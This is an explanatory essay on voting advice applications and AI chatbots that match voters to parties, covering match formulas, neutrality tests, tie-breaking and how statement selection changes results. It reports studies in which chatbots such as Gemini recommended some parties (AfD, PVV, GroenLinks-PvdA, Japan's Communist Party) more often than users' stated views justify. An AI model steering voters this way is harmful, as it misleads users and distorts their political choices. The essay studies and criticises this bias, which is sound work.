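# Matching voters to parties with an AI assistant without steering them

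## How policy matching works and why voters now ask chatbots

A voting advice application is an online tool that compares a voter's answers on a list of policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates, and reports how close each one is to the voter. Millions of Europeans consult one before an election. More recently, some voters have begun to ask for the same help from assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are general chatbots built on large language models. An assistant will discuss politics for as long as the voter likes, but it has no questionnaire and no fixed method for working out which party or candidate is closest. Voting advice applications have both, so they are the easier place to start.

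### From StemWijzer to Smartvote

The first voting advice application was the Dutch StemWijzer (roughly, "vote guide"), which came out in print in 1989 (Ladner and Pianzola 2015, *Voting Advice Applications*). By 1994 there was a computer version, which sold several thousand disks. The first online edition, for the parliamentary election of 1998, drew about 6,500 users. The 2023 edition drew over 9 million, according to Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026) in *Voting Advice Applications*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat started in 2002 and recorded around 26 million uses during the 2025 federal election, though one person can fill in the questionnaire more than once. Switzerland's Smartvote followed in 2003 and matches voters with individual candidates as well as parties. Vote Compass later took the format to Canada and Australia. A 2016 census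 counted 43 countries with such a tool, and by September 2025 the number had passed 80.

Dutch voters face a hard choice, which helps explain why the Netherlands went first. They had 37 parties on the ballot in 2021, and 15 parties won seats in October 2025. *Veelstemmig*, the report of the Dutch national election study by Huijsmans, Harteveld and colleagues, found that 40% of voters in the 2025 election settled on a party only in the last few days or on the day itself. Many voters gave priority to housing and health care but often could not tell which party stood for what on those issues.

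### One user, five steps

Kamoen and Liebrecht (2022) built a plain voting advice application for an experiment on voters' understanding, reported in *I Need a CAVAA*. It has 20 statements, most of them from StemWijzer and its rival Kieskompas, and is small enough to follow one user all the way through.

She first sees a statement, which is a policy proposal that she and the parties can each take a position on. One of the 20 statements is that citizens should be able to stop laws through a binding referendum. Tools used in real elections usually have between 30 and 75 statements.

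Next she chooses agree, neutral, disagree or no opinion. Other tools offer yes or no, or five grades of agreement, and some let her mark a statement as important to give it more weight in the result. Her answers and weights make up her profile. Earlier research that Kamoen and Liebrecht cite found that users have trouble understanding about one statement in five. They may not know a term ("dog tax"), or may know the term but not how high the tax is now. Users looked the matter up in only 1.4% of such cases. Otherwise they tended to guess the meaning or choose a neutral answer.

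The third component is the parties' positions, which someone has to record before the tool opens. Here the researchers read the parties' websites and coded each party's position on each statement. For other tools, the parties or candidates fill in the questionnaire themselves, or experts determine their positions from manifestos and media reports.

Then comes the match score, the number that says how close her profile is to a party. This tool uses the simplest rule there is:

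match score = (statements on which user and party give the same answer ÷ statements compared) × 100

Suppose her answers match Party A's on 13 of the 20 statements and Party B's on 12. Party A gets 65% and Party B gets 60%. Many tools also measure how far apart two answers are, and the choice of measure can change which party ranks first.

Last, the tool shows the user a percentage for each of eight parties. Most tools sort the parties from best match to worst, and many add a political map or a spider-web chart by policy area.

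The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. But the two parties are so close that replacing one statement on which she sided with A against B with one on which she sides with B against A would reverse their order, even though neither she nor the parties have changed their minds. The choice of parties matters too. The researchers included only the eight largest in the polls, so a ninth could not have come first, however close its views were to hers.

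### Issue voting and what it leaves out

Issue voting, or choosing by policy, is one respectable way to decide how to vote. Voting advice applications generally rely on the proximity version, in which a voter picks the party whose positions are closest to her own. Ladner and Pianzola trace this version to the economist Anthony Downs in 1957. Its appeal is democratic, because if representatives share the views of the people who elected them, parliament's positions should roughly match the public's.

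Policy matching leaves out many sensible reasons for a vote. A party may hold all the right positions but be bad at governing, or the voter may not believe its promises. In a flyer for the 2025 Dutch election, Utrecht University reminded voters that politics is also about trust, people and ideology. Matching also doesn't account for coalitions. The largest Dutch party in 2025 won 26 of 150 seats, so several parties have to negotiate the programme of any majority government. A voter might get more of what she wants from a 60% match that joins the cabinet than from a 65% match that never will. Where only one or two candidates have a realistic chance, she may prefer to vote tactically for her second choice to keep out her last.

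There is a decent case for leaving out qualities such as competence and honesty. An operator can document every party's position on a referendum in the same way and show the source. Scoring competence or honesty would require the operator to judge the parties, which a neutral tool is meant to avoid. But the final score then covers only part of the question "whom should I vote for?", and users may not notice.

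### What an assistant does differently

Voters can ask an assistant broader questions than a standard questionnaire covers. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT in September 2026. When he wondered aloud whether to go into his guiding principles, ChatGPT answered that it should not tell him how to vote but could investigate the candidates on criteria he chose. He then explained that he is on the left on immigration. He also said that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, which he could not have recorded on a standard questionnaire.

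So the voter can start anywhere and ask what a term means, which would help with the one statement in five that people misunderstand. But there is no fixed list of statements, so the issues covered depend on what the voter mentions and what the assistant adds, and two voters with the same opinions can have different conversations. The Senate race on Johnson's ballot shows another difficulty. On immigration, ChatGPT described the record of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, in some detail. Her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less on the subject, and ChatGPT said it had avoided filling the gap with generic Democratic positions. That was prudent, but it left Johnson knowing much less about Fetty Anderson's position than about Capito's.

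Chatbots also have no published formula for matching voters to candidates. A large language model writes its reply one fragment of text at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations, usually with some element of chance. The same question asked twice may therefore produce a different emphasis or a different candidate. If the assistant calls one candidate "closest to your values", the voter cannot check that by redoing a calculation. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models select sources. He also worried that an assistant may pick out material that reinforces a user's existing leanings, leaving people more confident without having learned much.

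Most assistants can now also search the web. In a process called retrieval, the software looks up documents or web pages before the model answers and gives their text to the model along with the question. Retrieval lets an assistant deal with a candidate who declared last month, long after the model's training ended, but it also makes the comparison depend on what the search finds. *AI and Elections*, a study by the American nonprofit States United, examined 402 answers collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI search early in 2026. It found no factual errors, a clear improvement on the first round a few months before. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 88.9% of the time. The worst case was Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates. The operator of a voting advice application can also leave parties out, but every user gets the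 same list and critics can see it, while a voter talking to an assistant has no easy way to notice a missing name.

A chatbot's answers can also change without the voter's knowledge. Partway through the study, Google's product switched from summaries of about 225 words to only a list of links for many election questions. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, suggested in *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a July 2026 New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that current assistants probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have already started to adapt by publishing more material in formats they think chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points.

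### Who uses which

The older tools still reach far more people, at least where they are well established. After the Dutch election of October 2025, a survey of 4,948 people for the interior ministry found that 63% of eligible voters reported having seen, heard or read something from an online voting aid (van de Koppel, 2026, *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025*). Of those who used the aids, 84% thought them easy to understand, compared with 64% for party manifestos. The 63% is a generous measure, since people can see something from a voting aid without completing one. Huijsmans and colleagues also found that attention to these tools had fallen slightly since 2023.

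The Dutch figure for assistants measures intended use. In AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), a survey of just over 1,000 people, 10% said they were likely to ask an AI tool for election advice, 13% said maybe and 77% said it was unlikely. The same month, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against such advice after finding that chatbots recommended two parties far too often.

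British surveys have measured actual use. In a survey that Spill published around the May 2026 local elections, 4.5% of respondents had used AI to help them decide how to vote, and 14.1% were open to doing so in future. Louise Luxton and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde found that 7% had used a chatbot to help them decide in the Scottish Parliament election, held the same day. Broader questions produce higher figures. According to Local Government Lawyer, a poll by the think tank Demos found that 20% of British adults had used a chatbot or AI search for election information.

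About half of U.S. adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the 2026 elections, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that 8%, three quarters wanted candidates' positions on issues and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). So roughly 3% of U.S. adults were asking chatbots for something like voting advice. In an April 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate (Verasight, 2026, *Views on AI in elections*).

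Between 3% and 7% of people in these British and American surveys had used an assistant to help decide how to vote. Even that small a share could matter in a close race. Use was more common among younger people. In Scotland the figure was 13% among 16- to 24-year-olds. In the Pew survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, against 4% of those aged 50 and over. Likely use also fell with age in the Dutch survey (University of Amsterdam, 2025), where 8.4% of people aged 35 to 54 were likely to ask an assistant, against 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

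Voting advice applications also attract young people, but early surveys found that the typical user was male, well educated and interested in politics. The audience has broadened since, and Kamoen and Liebrecht estimate that 30 to 40% of users have little education, interest or knowledge. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, hopes that assistants will reach more of these people, since many already use one for other reasons and it can answer at whatever level they need. That is plausible, but the age figures alone cannot confirm it, because a 25-year-old who asks ChatGPT about the election might have filled in a questionnaire anyway.

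### A photograph of the ballot

American ballots are long, and in 2026 some voters sent photos of theirs to a chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes two of these voters. One, Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, sent Claude a picture of his ballot before the Maryland primary and asked for bullet points on each candidate. He checked some of the links and filled in his ballot on the spot. This took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours of research the time before.

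Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, asked Claude whom to vote for, and it refused to say. When she asked instead for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, Claude gave her voter guides and an account of each race. In the mayoral race, she wanted above all to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, from taking one of the two places in the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced to the general election.

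Powers would have had a harder time than Taylor finding out whether Claude had favoured a candidate. He made his own decision, but he based it on summaries in which Claude had already chosen what to mention about each candidate, in what order and at what length. Taylor's case looks more worrying because Claude gave her a name, but she had asked for one and stated her aim, and she could have pressed Claude on why Bass was the safer choice.

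Making a voting advice application more mechanical does not stop it from ranking parties, because match scores put them in order. A party that scores 65 still ranks above one that scores 60 if the list is shuffled on the screen. A tool might avoid implicit ranking, which is an order that the user did not ask for or whose grounds she cannot see. It might also avoid steering, which means moving users towards a party for reasons other than their own stated views. But if every useful comparison makes some party look closer to the voter than the rest, what would it mean to help her without ranking the parties for her?

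## Deciding what neutrality requires

An assistant can respond to "Which party should I vote for?" in at least four ways, and only some of them are a problem. The user in the referendum example gave the same answer as Party A on 13 of 20 statements and as Party B on 12. Suppose she also agreed with Party C on 7, and the assistant has all of her answers.

| What the assistant does | Sample answer |
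|---|---|
| Recommends a party | "Vote for Party A." |
| Ranks the parties openly | "You agree with Party A on 13 of the 20 statements, Party B on 12 and Party C on 7. Every statement counts equally." |
| Ranks them implicitly | "Party A has a detailed plan for binding referendums. Party B has some reservations. There is also Party C." |
| Steers | "Your answers are closest to Party B." |

A recommendation goes further than an open ranking because it assumes that agreement on policy should settle the vote. Operators of voting advice applications often avoid recommending a party. In a statement carried by Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, the Dutch data protection authority said that Kieskompas and StemWijzer do not give voting advice at all. Reporting a match of "13 of 20" claims less than saying "vote for A", and the user can check it by counting, though some users will still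 treat the top of a list as advice.

An answer ranks parties implicitly if it puts party A first and describes its plan, says that B has reservations, and only names C. The user cannot see the grounds for that order. An assistant can create such a ranking through selection, order, wording or a hidden score. A ban on ranking, such as Brazil's, is easy to apply to a numbered list but much harder to apply to the adjectives an assistant uses to describe parties.

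The last sample answer is steering only because B is not the party closest to the user's stated views. If the user had agreed with B on 13 statements and A on 12, the same sentence would be true and harmless. Nobody can therefore recognise steering from the wording of one answer without also having the user's profile and doing a calculation, or comparing the results of many users. Steering can also be unintentional. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that the Dutch authority called the chatbots it tested "clearly", if "not deliberately", biased.

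Implicit ranking and steering can occur separately. The vague answer about referendums puts A first, which happens to be right for this user, so it does not steer her. An open ranking, with scores everyone can see, still steers if the operator picked the 20 statements to help A.

### Six tests

Social choice theorists, who formally study how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, write each demand down as an exact condition and then check whether any procedure can meet them all. The same method is useful for deciding what neutrality requires. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) recounts the field's most famous result. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no way of combining voters' rankings into one collective ranking can satisfy three modest-sounding conditions at once. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to a tool that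 advises one voter at a time, but people who call such a tool neutral may mean any of six conditions, and these conflict too.

| Test | A tool passes if |
|---|---|
| Equal rates | with *k* parties, each one is the best match for 1/*k* of users |
| Vote shares | each party's recommendation rate equals its share of the vote |
| Own party | a party-derived profile returns the party it came from, unless another party gave identical answers |
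| Name swap | when two parties exchange names but keep their positions, they exchange places in every result and nothing else changes |
| Every design | a user's best match stays the same under every defensible choice of statements, distance measure and weights |
| User's grounds | only the user's own answers and weights affect her result, and she can see how they do |

The name-swap test is the closest to what theorists mean by neutrality. Let M(v, z) be the party that a method returns for a voter with profile v when the parties hold positions z, and let σ swap the names. The method passes if

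M(v, σz) = σM(v, z)

Xia (2022) states the same condition for elections in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*. If the candidates' names change places on every ballot, they must change places in the result.

### Why counting recommendations misleads

Recommending each party equally often gives some voters a worse match unless the tool's users are evenly split among the parties. Suppose that 100 voters use a tool, and that 50 are nearest to party A, 30 to B and 20 to C. Equal rates would give each party 33⅓ recommendations. A would lose 16⅔ of the voters nearest to it, with 3⅓ going to B and 13⅓ to C. About 17 voters in 100 would therefore get a worse match just to make the totals equal. If 80 voters were nearest to A, the number would rise to about 47.

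Equal rates are correct in one case. An auditor who enters one profile derived from each party should see each party come first exactly once. There is no reason to expect equal rates with real voters.

Requiring a tool's recommendations to match vote shares has a similar fault, though it looks more realistic. People also vote on competence, loyalty and tactics, and a tool's users may not resemble the electorate. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) analysed Smartvote data from the 2023 Swiss election in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*. The Swiss People's Party won 27.9% of the vote, but only 9.8% of the users who named a preferred party chose it. If Smartvote's recommendations to those users had matched the vote, at least 18 in every 100 would have been matched best with the People's Party despite preferring another party. Matching vote shares is also unfair to a party founded since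 the last election, which has no vote share to match.

A large gap between recommendations and votes is still worth investigating. The Dutch authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its press release *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) put the two parties' polling at 20% and 16%. That gap alone proves little, since the test questions might have favoured those parties. The chatbots also often named them regardless of the preferences the user had expressed, a more damaging finding that International IDEA also reports.

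It is better to compare recommendations with users' own views. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to that person. Gemini named the far-right AfD for 29% of them, although only 15% had voted for it. Atkinson and Saproza then worked out everyone's nearest party with an open formula:

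closeness to party j = −Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here x is the voter's position on issue i, z is the party's position according to a survey of experts, and w is the importance the voter gave the issue. A perfect match scores zero, and disagreement moves the score further from zero when the issue is more important to the voter. The formula matched about 20% of the voters to the AfD. So the voters' stated preferences account for about 5 of the 14 points by which Gemini's rate exceeded the AfD's vote share, but not for the other 9 or so.

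Those 9 points may not all come from a bias towards the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may rate the centre-right CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want less immigration towards the AfD. That would be a factual disagreement about a party, but it would still change the voter's result for a reason that did not come from her.

A tool can recommend each party at the right overall rate and still advise individuals badly. In the example of 100 voters, it could send all 20 of C's voters to A and 20 of A's voters to C. The rates would stay at 50, 30 and 20, but 40 people would be matched with the wrong party. Gemini's shares for the CDU/CSU, the Social Democrats and the Greens were close to the actual vote, yet it agreed with the formula on the best party for just under 70% of individuals.

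### Testing the method instead

The own-party and name-swap tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on who the users are. An ordinary matching method should pass the own-party test easily, since a profile copied from Party A agrees with A on everything, so a failure needs explaining. It can happen even with a published formula. Smartvote ranks a party's list by averaging the scores of the candidates on it, and Berdoz and colleagues found that this favours lists whose candidates all think alike. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, half of list X's candidates might stand at 20 and half at 80, while all of list Y's stand at 60. A voter at 50 matches X's average position, but her average distance from X's candidates is 30 and from Y's only 10, so Y comes first. That result is defensible, since every candidate on Y is closer to her than any candidate on X, but it would surprise a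 voter who thought she had given X's party line.

The own-party test is weak because it covers only as many profiles as there are parties. Most voters agree with one party on some issues and another on others. A tool could pass the test by returning party A for A's exact profile and party B for B's, and still return A for everyone in between.

A name swap can also detect favouritism among those voters if the favouritism depends on the party's name. One explanation Atkinson and Saproza offer for the AfD result is that heavy media and academic attention has given the party a larger share of Gemini's training data. If the AfD's positions won fewer recommendations under another party's name, that would suggest the name caused the result, rather than a misreading of the party's programme. The swap requires some care when the model's training data already covers the real parties. A simple calculator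 that never uses the names passes the test automatically, even if its operator chose every statement to suit A.

### When two parties tie

A tie on stated views is the hard case, because those views cannot break it. Suppose a questionnaire has only two statements, weighted equally, one on referendums and one on rents. The user agrees only with party A on referendums and only with party B on rents. If a method has to name one party and names A, it has used something other than the user's answers to choose.

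If the parties' names are swapped, the user agrees with B on referendums and with A on rents. This is the same pattern as before with the statements in reverse order, so a method that treats all statements alike must name A again. But the name-swap test requires it to name B. So no method can treat the statements alike, treat the parties alike and always name a single winner.

Xia gives this proof for an election with two candidates and two voters who disagree. Here two statements replace the voters. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a more general version that covers chess tournaments and sports leagues as well as elections. When the available information doesn't distinguish two contestants, a rule can leave them tied or use something arbitrary from outside, such as a coin toss.

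When two candidates are equally close to a voter, Smartvote lists them alphabetically by surname. This fails the name-swap test, since a Zimmermann who became an Ammann would move up in ties without changing any policy position. Berdoz and colleagues estimate that tie-breaking can increase how often a candidate appears among the top places by up to 210%. They propose breaking ties with a random draw based on the voter's ID, so that each voter always gets the same order and no candidate benefits across all voters. This is fair to the candidates, but each voter still sees an order that has no basis in her answers, and it would be more honest to show her a tie.

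An assistant can legitimately break a tie by asking the user for more information. If she says that referendums matter more to her than rents, A moves ahead because of her own priorities. But the assistant's choice of question can decide the result. "How important are referendums to you?" lets her favour A but not B. A fairer question would mention both statements and ask which matters more to her.

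An assistant that has to name one party must break ties, and it will probably do so without telling the voter. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's February 2026 election. All five models recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions, although other parties were available. Where another party held the same positions, the voter's views cannot explain why the models chose the Communists over it.

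### When the design decides

Narrow leads are a difficulty as well as exact ties, because they can depend on the formula. Berdoz and colleagues scored the same Smartvote answers with seven distance measures. The Centre, a Swiss party, took 21.9% of the top places under Smartvote's current measure and 13.1% under the one it used until 2010. Since Smartvote has used both measures, it is hard to call either indefensible.

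If neutrality required a result to hold under every defensible design, a tool could not give a match to any voter whose best match changed with the formula. Each plausible new formula would leave more voters without a match. The requirement also conflicts with letting users decide what their match is based on. A user who decides that referendums should count double is choosing one design over others, and there is no reason her result should hold under weights she rejected.

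The comparison is still worth making, because a user who learns that A comes first under four of seven methods will trust A's lead less than one who learns that it comes first under all seven.

### The picture of politics behind the tool

All six tests assume that voters should compare parties, usually by policy. In *Electoral Dioramas*, the philosophers Fossen and van den Brink (2015) object to this assumption. They think a voting advice application is more like a diorama, a model scene that somebody has arranged, than the mirror many people take it for. A mirror would show the voter and the parties as they are, so the only worry would be distortion. But even with accurate party positions and correct arithmetic, the application would depend on a "picture of politics" in which voters arrive with settled policy preferences, parties offer competing programmes and an election turns preferences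 into policy.

People fight over what an election is about. In 2006 a Dutch anarchist collective published "stemijzer", a pun on StemWijzer that means roughly "voting crowbar", to raise issues that the mainstream tools had left out, such as NATO membership and free public transport. Political maps raise the same problem. The EU Profiler, made for the 2009 European Parliament election, placed users on one axis from left to right and another for or against European integration, though integration was largely a matter for national governments and outside the parliament's powers. A political scientist can use such a map to describe how parties compete, but giving it to voters as a guide also suggests that those two axes ought to matter to them.

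The objection also applies to what representatives are for. Anderson and Fossen, in *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory*, distinguish delegates, who carry out their voters' wishes, from trustees, who use their own judgement. Policy matching suits voters who want a delegate. Someone looking for a trustee has good reason to care more about a candidate's competence and values than about 20 separate proposals. Deliberative democrats, who think that political debate should improve people's opinions and not merely count them, object to treating a voter's first answers as final. They may value an assistant that challenges her opinions, even though this interferes with the input to policy matching. Anderson and Fossen conclude that avoiding favouritism between parties "is not the same as neutrality".

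That conclusion seems right, and a better questionnaire would not change it. A tool that compared leadership styles would also be based on a view of what politics is. The choice of what to compare can favour some parties, since a party that campaigns on its leader's record may do worse in a comparison of policies than one with a long list of proposals. But the objection defeats only the claim to be neutral about what politics is. An operator can still try to be even-handed between parties for a voter who has decided to compare policies.

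For that to work, she has to know what the tool compares and what it leaves out. Fossen and van den Brink themselves accept that developers who explain a tool's limits and let users change its settings are responding to the problem. In a shorter piece (2016), they ask developers to make their choices explicit and not hide them "behind claims to neutrality and scientific objectivity". Atkinson and Saproza similarly defend their own formula on the grounds that anyone can read and criticise its assumptions, whereas an assistant with hidden assumptions could nudge voters "under the guise of neutrality".

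However, disclosure can fail to help users. Smartvote publishes its numerical weights on its About page but does not show them beside the questions. A user who marks an issue as important may therefore not know how much more it counts. She needs the explanation at the point where the choice affects her.

### What to require

Three of the tests (own party, name swap and user's grounds) are necessary because each follows from the definition of steering. If a voter holds exactly party A's positions and the tool matches them with party B, that result needs a very good explanation. If a result changes when only the parties' names change, something other than the user's views has affected it. The name-swap test must still allow a tool to report a tie.

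The user's-grounds test is the hardest for an assistant. The invented Japanese voters differed in gender and region as well as in their views on 12 policy issues, according to APARC, a research centre at Stanford University. Miyazaki and Hall found that policy positions moved recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points and demographic details by 0.5 to 7. The models therefore responded mostly to policy, but a voter who hasn't asked for her gender to count should see no effect from it. She also has to be able to see the grounds for a recommendation, and Atkinson and Saproza point out that nobody can be completely certain why a language model made a particular one. The reasons an assistant gives may sound convincing even if they aren't what produced its answer.

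Vote shares and alternative designs are useful only as warnings. If the assistant recommends a party at a rate far above its vote share, that is a reason to calculate what rate the users' own views would have produced. If a user's best match changes with the formula, that is a reason to tell the user that the parties are close. It is a mistake to aim for equal recommendation rates among real voters, or to adjust the rates to match the vote, because both give some people a worse match in order to reach an overall target.

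A tool can pass all three necessary tests and still favour a party. The own-party and name-swap tests don't check how the statements were chosen, and a user can weight only the statements she sees. If the operator has left out the issues on which she agrees with B, she can check every step of the calculation and still not find out that B was closer to her views.

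## Choosing and wording the statements

Operators begin with far more proposals than they can use. Berdoz and colleagues report that for the 2019 Swiss election, the Smartvote team gathered over 1,500 from party and government websites, the media and the public, and cut them to 75 questions. Outside experts and some users then checked the draft.

Young and first-time voters draft the statements for Germany's Wahl-O-Mat with advice from experts. They write 80 to 100, and the parties answer every one. Political scientists check the answers and ask a party to revise any that look inconsistent. At a second workshop, the group picks the final 38, according to *In use millions of times*, a page by 3pc, the agency that designed the site. The 2025 federal edition also had 38, according to *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025), an announcement by bpb, the civic education agency that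 publishes the Wahl-O-Mat.

The people who select the final statements therefore know where every party stands. They need this information because a statement that every party supports can't help anyone choose. But somebody who also knew how voters would answer could use the same information to favour a party.

### The builders' rules and their practice

Most builders of voting advice applications publish similar rules for choosing statements. Parties must disagree about the statement, the issue must matter in the election, and the list should cover many policy areas. Survey researchers add that each statement should contain only one proposal. In *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave checked 954 statements against these rules. The statements came from 26 applications in nine countries, all made between 2002 and 2012.

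Builders did best at choosing statements on which parties disagree. On 93% of the statements, at least one party stood apart from the others. But on about a fifth of those, a single party opposed all the rest, and in a quarter of these cases the lone party had 5% of the vote or less. Such a statement does little to help users choose between the large parties, but if a user agrees with the lone party, only that party gains a match.

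The rule that issues must matter was harder to keep, because it conflicts with covering many areas. For 19 of the applications, Van Camp and colleagues could compare the statements with the parties' manifestos for the same election. The economy took up 23% of the manifestos but only 4% of the statements. Taxes and public finances took up 5% of the manifestos but 14% of the statements, perhaps because almost any policy can easily become a question about spending. Housing, which many Dutch voters put first in 2025, made up about 1% of all the statements. These tools are old, and a builder today would presumably include more statements about housing.

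About 17% of the statements contained more than one proposal. In 2011, Smartvote asked whether Switzerland should legalise the consumption of hard and soft drugs, as well as possession for personal use. A voter who would legalise cannabis but not heroin has no good answer, and a party with the same view may give the opposite answer. Another 19% were about having more or less of something, such as heavier punishment for repeat offenders. A voter who disagrees may be content with present sentences or want lighter ones, so two people with different views can count as a match.

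Statements are hard to word partly because of the need to be precise. Nearly everyone agrees that "environmental pollution should be tackled". Adding a measure and a deadline makes the statement informative, but it also gives people more than one thing to disagree with. Splitting the statement in two would help, but users are more likely to abandon a longer questionnaire.

### Half a million questionnaires

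Even when a list of statements follows all the rules, the builder still has to choose which ones to include. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) measured how much this choice matters, using the 50 statements shortlisted in 2007 for Doe De Stemtest, a Flemish voting application. Political scientists from four universities had balanced the shortlist across issues and between left and right, and the parties had accepted it, but the finished tool had room for only 36 statements.

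There are about 937 billion ways to pick 36 statements out of 50. The researchers drew 500,000 of these possible questionnaires at random. They already had answers to all 50 statements from a telephone survey of 1,000 randomly chosen Dutch-speaking Belgians, so they could work out which party came first for each respondent on each questionnaire, counting every statement equally.

The table shows each party's average share of first places. The standard deviation measures how widely that share varied across questionnaires. About two thirds of the questionnaires fell within one standard deviation of the average.

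| Party or alliance | Average share of first places | Standard deviation (points) | Vote in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists (SP.A-Spirit) | 39.2% | 7.2 | 16.3% |
| Christian Democrats (CD&V-N-VA) | 16.0% | 4.1 | 29.6% |
| Far right (Vlaams Belang) | 12.5% | 3.6 | 19.0% |
| Liberals (VLD-Vivant) | 6.8% | 3.9 | 18.8% |
| Greens (Groen!) | 3.8% | 2.5 | 6.3% |

The Christian Democrats' share ranged from 5% to 32%, Vlaams Belang's from 4% to 26% and the Liberals' from 0.3% to 23%, even though the voters, the parties' positions and the formula were the same every time. The shares varied even more when the researchers gave more weight to statements on issues that a party emphasised in its manifesto.

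Extreme results are rare: about two thirds of the questionnaires gave the Christian Democrats between 12% and 20%, so a builder who picked one at random would seldom do the party great harm. But 8 points is a lot in an election, and a builder could deliberately choose an extreme questionnaire. The simulation probably also understates how much real tools differ. Any two of its questionnaires shared at least 22 statements because they drew on the same 50, whereas two independent teams start from different lists. Among Dutch voters who used both StemWijzer and Kieskompas in 2006, only 43% got the same advice from both, according to a study that Walgrave and colleagues cite. Those tools also had different answer scales, so the statements explain only part of the gap.

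None of this shows which questionnaire was the right one. The Socialists averaged 39% of first places and won 16% of the vote, but a tool doesn't have to reproduce the vote. The shortlist may have leaned towards them, or many Flemish voters may have agreed with them on policy but chosen another party for other reasons. Drawing statements at random from the shortlist can't distinguish between these explanations, because the draw keeps whatever lean the list has.

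Berdoz and colleagues used the answers that Smartvote users and candidates in the canton of St. Gallen gave in 2023 to find the questions that most favoured each party. With its best 12 questions, the Green Party would have appeared among the top recommendations 120% more often. The largest gain for any party was 261%. The researchers rate this kind of manipulation as unlikely. It requires knowing how voters will answer, but a pre-election survey like the Belgian one would supply that information.

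Repeating an issue can also favour a party. If a questionnaire includes one question about allowing something and another about banning it, the issue counts twice. Berdoz and colleagues found clusters of Smartvote questions on which voters' answers correlated at about 0.8. Those topics influenced the result more than a user would guess from the weights she had set.

### One voter, two winners

Suppose that a builder has eight statements and room for six. The last column shows which of two possible questionnaires each statement appears in.

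| Policy area | Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Hold binding referendums | Yes | Yes | No | Both |
| Schools | Ban phones in classrooms | Yes | Yes | No | Both |
| Housing | Cap private rents | Yes | No | Yes | Both |
| Taxes | Abolish inheritance tax | No | Yes | No | Both |
| Energy | Build nuclear power stations | Yes | Yes | No | First |
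| Transport | Allow cars in the city centre | Yes | Yes | No | First |
| Energy | Pay for home insulation from public funds | Yes | No | Yes | Second |
| Transport | Make city buses free | Yes | No | Yes | Second |

On the first questionnaire, the voter agrees with party A on four statements and with party B on two, so A wins by 67% to 33%. The second questionnaire replaces the statements about nuclear power and cars with statements about insulation and buses, and B wins by the same margin.

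Both questionnaires meet the rules, since they cover the same six policy areas and the parties disagree on every statement. That disagreement makes the result more fragile, because each such swap cuts A's lead by two. Two swaps can therefore overturn a lead of three statements, even in a questionnaire of 36. If she had answered all eight, the parties would have tied at four each.

### Left and right as a yardstick

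Judging a selection of statements requires some idea of which party each voter should match. Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, used a classic model of issue voting, in which voters belong with the party nearest to them on a single left-right line. They found that results from the same Belgian application resembled the model. When the questionnaire had more left-right statements, more left-wing voters matched with left-wing parties and more right-wing voters with right-wing parties.

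However, the extra left-right statements also favoured parties with more extreme positions. Parties did worse when the questionnaire had more statements on salient issues, which is awkward for builders who want to cover what matters most.

Using a left-right model as the yardstick assumes that one line is enough to describe what a voter wants. Someone who wants both higher taxes on the rich and much less immigration might place herself in the middle. If a questionnaire matched her with a party that shared both views but stood far from the middle, the match would count as a mistake. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because adding left-right statements almost has to bring the results closer to a left-right model.

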